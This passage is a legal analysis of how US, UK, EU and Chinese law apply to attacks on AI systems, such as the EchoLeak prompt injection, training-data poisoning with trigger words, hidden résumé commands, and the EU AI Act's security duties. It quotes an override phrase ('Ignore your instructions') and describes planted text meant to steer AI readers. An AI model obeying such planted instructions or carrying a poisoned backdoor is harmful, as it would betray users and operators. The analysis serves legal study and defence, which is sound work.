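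On Khanna's reading, an outsider who used the EchoLeak flaw to obtain a company's files through Microsoft's Copilot would not have committed the access offence. A prosecutor could reply that the outsider accessed the files by using Copilot as a tool.

Both sides can find support in the Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent away, and won a court order against the company. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside, reasoning that the CFAA concerns access by a person and that the agent is a tool, so the user was the person who accessed Amazon's computers.

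An attacker could argue that if Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers by sending instructions to an agent, someone who hides instructions in an email does not access a company's files either. A prosecutor would answer that Comet's users wanted the agent to shop, whereas no employee wanted Copilot to give files to a stranger, so only the attacker was using the tool for that purpose. This answer is persuasive, but the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it noted that hardly any earlier case law dealt with agents.

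State law may be a better fit. California's computer crime statute also covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed" without permission, which is quite a good description of someone who writes a hidden instruction. Even with this wording, Amazon's claim under the state law failed for the same reason as its federal one.

Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. This would cover EchoLeak, but it might also cover harmless manipulation. Khanna's article, as a demonstration, opens with a sentence telling AI readers to find it "extremely insightful". An assistant that obeyed would be acting outside its user's objectives, yet hardly anyone would want to prosecute Khanna. The amendment would need to require that the manipulation cause harm or obtain something valuable.

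### Damage without entry

The other offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), does not require unauthorised access. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation to a protected computer. Courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected. "Damage" covers "any impairment" of the integrity or availability of a system, program or data. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, singles out this offence because many attacks on AI need no unauthorised access.

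In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues judged whether each of the main attacks on learning systems would violate the CFAA. The table gives most of their results. Under the narrow reading, an attack violates the CFAA only if it gets around a technical barrier.

| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
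| Copying a model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Making a model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Van Buren* largely adopted the narrow reading a year later, so the damage offence is now the main route to prosecuting poisoning. But when Siva Kumar and colleagues answered "yes" for poisoning, they assumed that the attacker is a registered user who sends misleading feedback straight to a system that retrains on it. They did not consider an outsider who publishes a web page and waits for a system to train on it.

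Suppose prosecutors charge the kettle manufacturer that filled the web with pages linking the word "brimlock" to praise for its products. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, the government must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Its argument would run as follows:

1. The manufacturer knowingly caused the transmission of information to the retailer's computers.
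2. The information impaired the integrity of the retailer's assistant.
3. The manufacturer intended that impairment.
4. Nobody had authorised it.

If all four statements are true, the manufacturer is guilty. A defence lawyer would have something to say about each.

### Who transmitted the text

The manufacturer uploaded its pages to its own website, and the retailer's crawler copied them from there. Albert and colleagues observe that when somebody plants text for a system to find, an innocent third party arguably transmits it. They see this as a reason to limit liability.

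The prosecution would stress that the offence covers whoever "causes" a transmission, and the manufacturer published the pages so that crawlers would collect them. Albert and colleagues cite a decision that a company knowingly caused a transmission when it placed a cookie, a small tracking file, on a customer's computer. The comparison is imperfect because a website sends a cookie to a particular visitor's computer, while a page stays on a server until somebody requests it.

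A dispute about the Boston subway supports the opposite reading. Students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on how to ride for free, and the transit authority argued that giving the talk would be a damaging transmission under this section. At a hearing in August 2008, the judge said the law probably did not cover publication to an audience. He added that "information" appears in the section beside "program", "code" and "command", which suggests that it means something technical. The case then settled, so there is no written opinion.

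This reasoning would protect most articles and reviews, even misleading ones. It would protect the brimlock pages less well, because their only real audience is software. Another court, also cited by Albert and colleagues, defined the listed items as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". A page that exists only to teach a model a secret rule comes close to meeting that definition.

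Someone who manipulates feedback is much easier to prosecute than someone who publishes web pages, because a customer who clicks on one star sends that rating directly to the retailer.

### Whether a model that learned as designed is damaged

The leading decision on damage is the Sixth Circuit's *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), in which a home builder sued a union over a campaign of phone calls and emails. According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the court accepted the builder's claim about damaging transmissions and rejected its claim about access. The court used dictionary definitions to interpret the statute, under which integrity includes an "uncorrupted condition" and "soundness". A transmission that weakens a sound system therefore causes damage.

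*Pulte* helps the prosecution because no single email did any harm, just as no single brimlock page would. But together the messages stopped the company from sending and receiving calls and emails, which is a loss of availability. A poisoned assistant still answers questions as quickly as before, so the prosecution would have to rely on a loss of integrity alone.

The defence would argue that the training program did what its developers wrote it to do. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that can be argued both ways. A start-up invites internet users to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious, and trains a credit-scoring model on the ratings. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarding and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and later defaults. One could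 argue that the teenagers planted a hidden flaw in the model, or that they merely followed the start-up's badly chosen rules.

Calo and colleagues compare the second view to the case of Kane, a gambler who discovered that pressing the buttons of a poker machine in a certain order made it pay out. A federal court found no CFAA violation because he had not circumvented any security measure. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to the damage offence, which does not require circumvention.

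The argument that the system worked as designed would also excuse viruses and mail floods. A computer that runs a virus is executing instructions as its designers intended, and a mail server that collapses under a flood of messages was built to accept messages. A harder problem for the prosecution is deciding what to compare the poisoned model with. If the retailer retrains its assistant every week, it can show that the new version is worse than an earlier one without the flaw. But a model pre-trained on brimlock pages was never uncorrupted, because its weights did not exist when the manufacturer published the pages. The retailer could argue instead that the poison damaged its training data, but that data is an accurate copy of what was on the web.

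The purpose of a system also affects how easy it is to show damage. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the recommended dose for a tenth of patients by 359%. A dosing model has right and wrong answers, so a prosecutor could show that such a change made it worse. They found it much less clear whether manipulation damages an open-ended system such as Tay, which was meant to learn from strangers.

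A small effect might be enough, because the definition of damage covers "any impairment". However, the Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren* that damage means technological harm of the kind hackers typically do, such as corrupting files. A secret rule planted in a model's weights resembles a corrupted file, but a change that makes the model rate one kettle slightly lower is harder to describe that way.

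The damage offence is even harder to apply to attacks at inference. When a research agent repeats a false restaurant recommendation from a web page, the attacker has changed one answer and left the system as it was. Albert and colleagues think courts are more likely to find damage if the effect lasts, reaches other users or interrupts the service. A hostile note in an assistant's memory lasts, but it usually affects only one person. Courts have generally held that merely disclosing information is not damage, so an attack like EchoLeak would have to come under the access offence or some other law.

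### Intent and the other sources

Courts treat harm as intended under the CFAA if causing it was the person's "conscious objective". The manufacturer could argue that its objective was to sell kettles. This defence is weak if the plan could work only by planting a secret rule in the model, because the manufacturer then had to impair the model to make the sales. The defence is stronger for a marketing agency that believed its articles would inform an assistant just as they inform people.

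The prosecution must also show that the damage resulted from the manufacturer's pages, although the model learned from an enormous number of other documents. Albert and colleagues add that language models develop behaviour their makers did not expect, which makes it harder to blame any one source. The difficulty depends on the attack. If "brimlock" appears nowhere else on the web, the model almost certainly learned its response to the word from the manufacturer's pages. There may be thousands of other explanations if the model has only come to favour one brand slightly more.

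Prosecutors might avoid the problem by charging an attempt. Calo and colleagues point out that the CFAA also punishes attempts, so the government could rely on what the manufacturer intended even if it could not prove that the pages had any effect. That would be most useful against people who announce that they want to damage AI models, as the organisers of some protest campaigns have.

A company can also bring a civil claim if it suffers at least $5,000 of damage or loss in a year. The cost of restoring a system to its earlier condition counts as loss, and retraining even a modest language model can cost more than $5,000, so the threshold is unlikely to prevent a claim.

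### Permission and free speech

In this offence the words "without authorization" apply to the damage. The retailer's permission for anyone to post reviews is therefore not a complete defence, because it does not extend to corrupting the assistant. Calo and colleagues make the opposing argument with the example of a television advertisement containing sounds that secretly give commands to a voice assistant. The harm comes through voice control, which the assistant's makers deliberately left open, so the sender arguably used it with authorisation. The retailer likewise chose to train on whatever its crawler collected.

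The last objection is that publishing is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Albert and colleagues note that American courts extend this protection to computer code but allow more regulation of code because of what it does. They doubt that a prosecution based on a plain English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive, and suggest that a court might read the CFAA narrowly to avoid the constitutional question. A court could instead treat the sentence as a means of operating a machine and deny it protection. In an earlier case about trading software, judges denied protection to instructions that users were meant to follow mechanically.

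These arguments would not protect everyone equally. The truthful review of the one noisy kettle in ten has a very strong claim to protection, because it is an accurate statement about a product. Commands in white text on a white page have a weak claim, because their author hid them from human readers. A manufacturer that makes false claims about its own kettles would gain little from the First Amendment, which does not protect false advertising.

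Despite these objections, the case is fairly strong against someone who tries to break a system by sending it thousands of false ratings that it retrains on. It is much weaker against someone who only publishes web pages, and it probably fails if the pages are accurate.

### British and European law

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the American damage offence. It applies to a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and who intends to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The word "reliability" describes the harm from poisoning better than most of the CFAA's wording does.

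Two of the American objections are also much weaker under British law. The British offence covers causing an act as well as doing it, so it matters less that the retailer's crawler fetched the page. The attacker's intention need not relate to any particular computer, so it would not help an attacker to say that the pages were meant for AI models in general. The prosecution would still have to prove that the act was unauthorised and that the attacker knew it.

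The High Court considered the limits of permission in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), under an earlier version of section 3. A teenager had used a program to send about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. The trial judge found that he had no case to answer, because the purpose of an email server is to receive email. The High Court disagreed, holding that anyone who runs an email server implicitly consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. The court suggested considering how the company would have replied if he had asked first.

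A shop that invites reviews gives a similar implied consent, which surely covers mistaken and harsh reviews. Under the reasoning in *Lennon*, it would not cover a thousand invented ratings meant only to change the assistant's answers. Asking whether the shop would have agreed to a review is a poor test by itself, because many shops would also refuse a harsh but honest one. The sender's purpose is a better guide, since the harsh reviewer is trying to tell people something.

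*Lennon* is less helpful for marketing articles, which are written both to communicate with readers and to influence software. It may not apply at all to pages on the attacker's own site. Lennon sent his emails to the company's server, but a web publisher sends the retailer nothing, so a court might decide that publishing a page is not an act in relation to the retailer's computer.

European Union Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise certain attacks on information systems. Article 4 covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system's functioning, including by inputting data. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data on a system. Both articles apply only to intentional acts done "without right", and states need not punish minor cases.

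Article 4 would suit an attack that makes an assistant useless to everybody, but a backdoor doesn't interrupt the assistant's service. Article 5 looks more useful to prosecutors, because a model's weights are data and training on poisoned text alters them. But the retailer's own program makes the alteration, so a court would have to attribute it to the person who supplied the text. The phrase "without right" raises the question of consent again, because it means without authorisation from the system's owner or permission under national law. The directive only sets minimum rules, so the outcome could differ between member states.

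### What courts have dealt with so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a prosecution or judgment anywhere for poisoning a model's training data. A Chinese case about air pollution is similar in principle. Environmental officials in Xi'an repeatedly entered a monitoring station and blocked the air sampler with cotton gauze, which made the air seem cleaner than it was. A court convicted them of damaging a computer information system, even though they had tampered only with what the system measured and not with its software. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court made the decision a guiding case for lower courts.

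The reasoning could extend to someone who feeds false data to a learning system, since the monitoring equipment also worked correctly on a bad input. But the officials entered the station and interfered with its equipment, so their case does not settle what would happen to someone who only publishes a web page.

In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court imposed a sanction over hidden instructions meant for AI, and in August hidden instructions came to light in a US court filing. Neither event shows that planting such text is a computer crime. Brazil's labour courts have no criminal jurisdiction, and judges can generally punish deception in their own proceedings without relying on a hacking law.

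OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued two competitors in separate American cases, first Pathway Medical in 2025 and then Doximity. It accused both of getting into its service under false pretences and using prompts designed to reveal its confidential instructions. These are allegations, and even a ruling for OpenEvidence would give little guidance on text planted on the web, because the cases concern people who used the service directly. The suits show why Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, warn companies about trade secrets, since a company that cannot prove hacking may still be able to prove that somebody took confidential information.

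### The risk to security researchers

The same uncertainty affects people who test these systems to make them safer. Calo and colleagues note that the CFAA has no exception for research, whereas the federal law against breaking copy protection has one for encryption research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change this policy at any time and that the policy does not stop companies from suing.

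Companies sometimes describe unwelcome testing as hacking. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people for good-faith research. More than 350 researchers and other experts signed a letter calling for such legal protection. Albert and colleagues support these promises but would prefer a change in the law, because a company could withdraw its promise.

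Breaking a website's terms now carries less risk of criminal liability. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by giving them false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., held in 2020 that this would not make them criminally liable under the CFAA. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), *Van Buren* has since eased researchers' concerns without removing them. Breach-of-contract claims have partly replaced CFAA claims. It is still unclear how the act applies to attacks on AI.

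The damage offence poses a particular risk for poisoning experiments. A researcher who plants false data in a live product to see whether its answers change intends the impairment that the law describes, and a good motive may not be a defence. A researcher can avoid the problem by getting the company's permission or by working on a private copy. Most experimenters who have studied these attacks, including those who invented the Mexican restaurant, used something like a private copy.

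This caution protects the public as well as the researchers, but it is also one reason so little is known about how commercial systems respond to poisoned data. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that legal threats based on terms of service mostly deter researchers, who read the terms, since serious attackers ignore them. An unclear criminal law probably has the same effect, because researchers publish under their own names, while the owner of a thousand false accounts may be impossible to identify.

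## What security the law requires of those who build and run the systems

A law against attackers does little good if nobody can find them, but the company that trains on their data is easier to find and decides what its system learns from. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires companies to secure "high-risk" AI systems and names data poisoning among the attacks they must guard against. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment.

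### Which systems the duty covers

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used in certain areas, such as recruitment, education, credit or law enforcement, and poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system that is part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, can also be high-risk.

A program that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, as would the credit-scoring model that the skateboarding teenagers misled. The shopping assistant almost certainly would not be, so Article 15 would not oblige the retailer to protect customers from paid reviews, even if those reviews lead them to waste money on a noisy kettle.

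The duty falls on the provider. An employer that buys a screening program is a deployer, and its main task is to follow the provider's instructions for using the program. If the provider instructs employers to remove invisible text from résumés before screening, an employer that skips this step may be in breach even though the provider has met its own duty.

### What Article 15 requires

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, has five paragraphs. In simplified form, they are:

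1. A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring performance.
3. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, and by what measure.
4. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
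5. The system must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit its vulnerabilities to try to change how people use it, what it produces or how well it performs.

Paragraph 5 adds that the provider must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

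The act requires an "appropriate" level of security but doesn't define it numerically. Nolte and colleagues explain that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that some risk may remain if it is acceptable. The provider must balance security against the act's other requirements and review that balance regularly. They add that nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, because attackers keep adapting.

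For poisoning, the article probably requires simple, familiar precautions but not guarantees that greatly reduce accuracy. A provider that trains on public submissions would have trouble arguing that it need not limit how much each person contributes. It could reasonably reject a vote among 250 models if that made its system much less accurate, because the article also requires appropriate accuracy. The words "where appropriate" also let a provider leave out measures against attacks that cannot reach its system. A company whose own staff write all its training examples does not need to limit public contributions, although it still has to consider any ready-made model it starts from.

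The article defines "model poisoning" as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", such as that ready-made model. The term would apply when a company downloads a tampered open-weight model and fine-tunes it. "Model flaws" is much vaguer. It could mean only programmers' mistakes, which a poisoned model need not contain. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the phrase as any weakness that lets somebody exploit a vulnerability specific to AI.

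One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI is to imagine that the provider replaces the model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules. If the vulnerability disappears, it was specific to AI. This test can classify similar cases differently. For example, vulnerability to a hidden command in a résumé to rank the applicant first is specific to AI because a keyword search would ignore the command, but vulnerability to a hidden list of skills is not, because the search would count them. The provider still has to deal with the hidden skills, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers all of a system's vulnerabilities.

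The list of attacks does not mention retrieved pages or stored notes. A hidden instruction could count as an input designed to make the model err. A false statement on a web page fits less well, because a model that reports it accurately has arguably made no mistake. However, Nolte and colleagues regard the list as incomplete by design, and a planted statement that changes the system's outputs falls within the general duty.

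### The same bad data, by accident or by design

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the AI Act, on robustness, as covering accidental causes and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate ones. But in machine learning, "robustness" includes resistance to attack, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts accidents as cyber threats. The AI Act nevertheless accepts a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of compliance with Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers the article's requirements.

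It is seldom possible to tell from bad data which paragraph of the law applies to it. Suppose a screening program retrains on the résumés of people whom employers have hired, and a thousand of those résumés make the same false claim about what a certificate qualifies its holder to do. People may have copied the mistake from a popular résumé template, or the company that sells the certificate may have paid them to include it.

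On paper, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own errors than over strangers. That reasoning holds for a software bug, but a provider has no more control over a stranger's template than over a stranger's fraud. The provider often cannot tell the two apart when the data arrives, so the safe course is to meet the stricter standard for both accidents and attacks.

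Paragraph 4 also requires both technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Read literally, paragraph 5 leaves out some of the most useful precautions against poisoning, such as vetting the contractors who write training examples or deciding which employees may add a new data source. Nolte and colleagues think it is unclear whether the duty of cybersecurity implicitly includes such measures.

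### What to measure, and for how long

A provider can choose how to measure accuracy, and the choice can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose a program checks 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contain a forged qualification. It catches 90 of the forgeries and raises no false alarms, so it is right 99.9% of the time. After an attack it catches none, but it is still right 99% of the time. According to Nolte and colleagues, the act also calls for accuracy figures for the particular groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. That would help expose an attack on one of those groups, but not an attack on a handful of individuals.

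"Consistent" performance is harder still, because the act does not define it. One possible measure, which Nolte and colleagues take from machine-learning research, is low variance in a score over time, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. But variance does not depend on the order of the scores. If a program's accuracy alternates between 94% and 96% from one version to the next, the variance is 1. If it falls by 0.1 points with every version, from 95% to 92% over 31 versions, the variance is only 0.8. The steadily worsening program would therefore look more consistent than the fluctuating one, and a program that improved quickly would look less consistent than either. A minimum score on a fixed test would guard better against slow poisoning, if the test covers what the attacker wants to change.

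The act also doesn't define "lifecycle", which might include design and development. The act exempts systems still in development unless the developer tests them in real-world conditions. This exemption makes little difference to poisoning, because a backdoor planted during development is still there when the provider releases the system and has to comply.

The special rule for systems that continue to learn covers feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs return as training data. It does not directly address poisoned data, which comes from outside the system, but a feedback loop can preserve the effects of poisoning. If false data makes a screening program reject every graduate of one college, employers hire none of them, and the program never receives the examples that would correct it. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model that does not keep learning can also change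 the conditions it later encounters, and that the general duty of accuracy may require its provider to address this.

The act is also difficult to apply because it regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system also has databases, filters, a user interface and perhaps a search tool. A successful attack in the laboratory, such as the experiment with poisoned votes, does not show whether a product with its own safeguards would fail. A robust model would not make a product safe if its search tool supplied false pages. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. They acknowledge that the components can depend on one another, and this is a serious problem for their method. In EchoLeak, the danger came from combining email search and file access with a model that would follow a stranger's instructions,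 so testing the search tool alone would have missed it.

### Who counts as an "unauthorised third party"

Someone who steals a password and edits the training data is plainly an unauthorised third party. Most potential poisoners are harder to classify. A job applicant has the employer's permission to submit a résumé, and the author of a website needs no permission to publish. Paragraph 5 covers neither of them if "unauthorised" refers to access, but it can cover both if the word refers to changing the system's outputs, because the provider never agreed to let them exploit a vulnerability to do so.

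The reading based on outputs fits the rest of the paragraph better. Outsiders can often poison training data or submit misleading inputs without accessing the provider's computers. On the access reading, the paragraph would name these attacks but not cover many of the people who carry them out. Recital 76 of the act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, refers to "malicious third parties", which suggests that motive matters more than permission. Recitals are not binding, but they help explain the articles.

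A draft European technical standard for Article 15 supports the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, counts any attempt to alter an asset as an attack, but counts attempts to access or use one only if they are made without permission. Its definition of cybersecurity repeats the word "malicious" from the recital, although its introduction uses "unauthorized".

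A broad reading also does less harm here than it would in criminal law, because it would only require the provider to prepare for what the applicant or the website's author might do, without making either of them guilty of anything. The provider therefore does not need to decide whether an artist who uses Nightshade is malicious. The altered pictures affect a model in the same way whatever the artist's motive, and the provider has to choose its defences before it knows who will test them.

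The law is harder to apply to insiders. Employees and paid raters have permission to handle the data and may not be third parties, so the general duty in paragraph 5, read literally, would not cover deliberate poisoning by them. But the list of attacks in the same paragraph does not specify who carries them out. Paragraph 4 could also apply, because it covers errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems" and does not expressly require them to be accidental. A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that it had no duty to protect the system against its own raters.

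### General-purpose models

The builder of a screening program often starts with a language model that another company trained. The builder has no control over the web text used to train that model, and probably cannot find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The company that trained the model is better able to prevent one.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires some of these companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The companies must also test these models by attacking them. Article 55 is in a different chapter from Article 15, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

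| | Article 15, robustness | Article 15, cybersecurity | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main concern | Accidents | Deliberate attacks | Attacks, leaks and misuse |
| Required level | As resilient as possible | Resilient, with appropriate solutions | Adequate protection |
| Names data poisoning | No | Yes | No |
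| Starting date | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already applies |

Going by their dictionary definitions, "adequate" means good enough and "appropriate" means right for the situation, so Article 55 could impose the weaker duty. Nolte and colleagues give this reading some weight because a model with many uses faces risks that are hard to predict. But they note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the act each use one word for both, which makes it hard to base a legal difference on the English wording alone.

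The more important difference is in what each article covers. The recital that explains Article 55 mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and ways around safety measures. Several of these concern keeping the model's weights secret, and none expressly concerns its training data. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the poisoning attacks named in Article 15. This is reasonable, but a company that didn't want to pay for checks on its training data could more easily argue that they weren't required under Article 55 than under Article 15.

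Article 55 also imposes no duty of robustness. If a model learns from an old joke that glue belongs in pizza sauce, a duty limited to cybersecurity would not apply, because nobody has attacked the model. The duty would apply if a company posted the same advice to mislead the model.

Models without systemic risk have no cybersecurity duty under this part of the act. Many useful models fall well below the threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations for each weight and each token. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, this gives:

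6 × 13 billion weights × 260 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

That is about one five-hundredth of the threshold. If a company built a high-risk system on such a model, the system would have to satisfy Article 15, but the model's developer would have no matching duty under Article 55.

The act partly fills this gap through Article 25, which, as amended in 2026, requires the supplier of a model and the provider of the high-risk system that uses it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. Such an agreement could require the supplier to describe where it got its training text and how it filtered that text. But the supplier could not disclose what it does not know, such as the trigger of an undiscovered backdoor.

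### Approving a system that will change

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements. For some products, an outside body takes part. The assessment covers the version examined, so a system that retrains every month will soon differ from the one that passed.

Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Repeating the assessment after every update would make online learning impractical, so the article has an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

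The provider of a screening program might, for example, document a plan to retrain once a month, accept at most five ratings from each account and release a new version only if it scores at least 90% on a fixed test. But what the program learns under this plan will depend on future data, so a poisoned update could satisfy every condition. An attacker might make the program favour holders of one obscure certificate without changing its overall test score.

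Such an update is arguably still a substantial modification, since the provider planned the retraining but not the bias. But the provider would have no reason to ask for a new assessment until somebody discovered the poisoning, so protection depends mostly on the quality of the tests in the original plan. Assessors should therefore examine who can contribute data and what the tests would miss, as well as how the first version performs.

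The 2026 amendment creates a similar problem for older systems. Article 15 will not apply to a system that is on the market before the starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, a provider that sells one copy before that date can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

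Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether new weights count as a new design. If they do, a system retrained every month could lose its exemption after the first significant update. If they don't, it could keep learning from strangers' data for years with no duty under Article 15 to guard against poisoning. The most sensible approach seems to be a compromise in which routine retraining by the original method leaves the design unchanged, but adding a source that outsiders can write to, such as public ratings, counts as a significant change because it opens the system to a new kind of attack. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, companies have an incentive to release learning systems before the deadline.

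### Dates and enforcement

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 starts to apply to systems in areas such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
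| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they are older |

The amendment's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs considerably. The delay leaves job and loan applicants without this protection for another sixteen months.

Under the amendment, Article 15 does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 if the product's own law gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. It will be hard to judge whether a product law protects against poisoning as well as Article 15 does while the requirements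 of Article 15 remain unsettled.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising certain systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties if the company does not cooperate. It can also order a company to keep data and documents. Such an order could preserve the saved contexts and old model versions that an investigator needs, but not records the company deleted before the order arrived.

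### The unfinished technical standard

In EU product regulation, laws state general requirements and technical standards fill in the details. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but companies may show compliance in other ways. The Commission asked for AI standards by 30 April 2025, but the draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, did not appear until May 2026.

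The draft follows the wording of Article 15 closely. It has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for data poisoning, and a later section on testing a system's resistance to it. The draft applies to high-risk systems, though companies with other systems can use it too. It also covers organisational solutions, which paragraph 5 of the article leaves out.

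The draft's definition of data poisoning is broader than the one used here because it includes data that a system reads or retrieves while in use. Under it, the invented restaurant in the Reddit thread would count as poisoning. The draft defines indirect prompt injection separately. The broader definition is useful to providers because an attacker who cannot get text into the training data may well try the search results next.

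CEN and CENELEC state in the draft standard that it does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable when no certified defence works for a large language model. But it means that a company could follow the standard, benefit from the presumption of conformity and still sell a system with a backdoor. Following the standard would show only that the company took a recognised set of precautions.

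The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026). As of early December, the result does not appear to have been announced publicly. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if this consultation goes well. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. This could be a real problem in a field where attacks change quickly, because a gap that an expert spotted in May 2026 might remain in the published standard.

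The cybersecurity standard would be ready in early 2027 if it moved at the same pace as the AI standard for quality management. In late October 2025 the two organisations were weeks away from opening the consultation on the quality management standard. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

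An adopted standard creates the presumption only after further steps by the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the act, then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. If the Commission finds the cybersecurity standard too weak, providers could have a legal duty in December 2027 but no agreed way to show they have met it.

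### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

Providers may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under both laws and meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it is treated as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

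The rule saves a company from proving the same thing twice, but it could also leave poisoning unaddressed, because a product with encrypted connections, strong passwords and prompt software updates can still learn from poisoned résumés. The recital to the amendment limits this risk by stating that the rule applies only to the extent that the company's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates would therefore not excuse a provider from dealing with poisoning.

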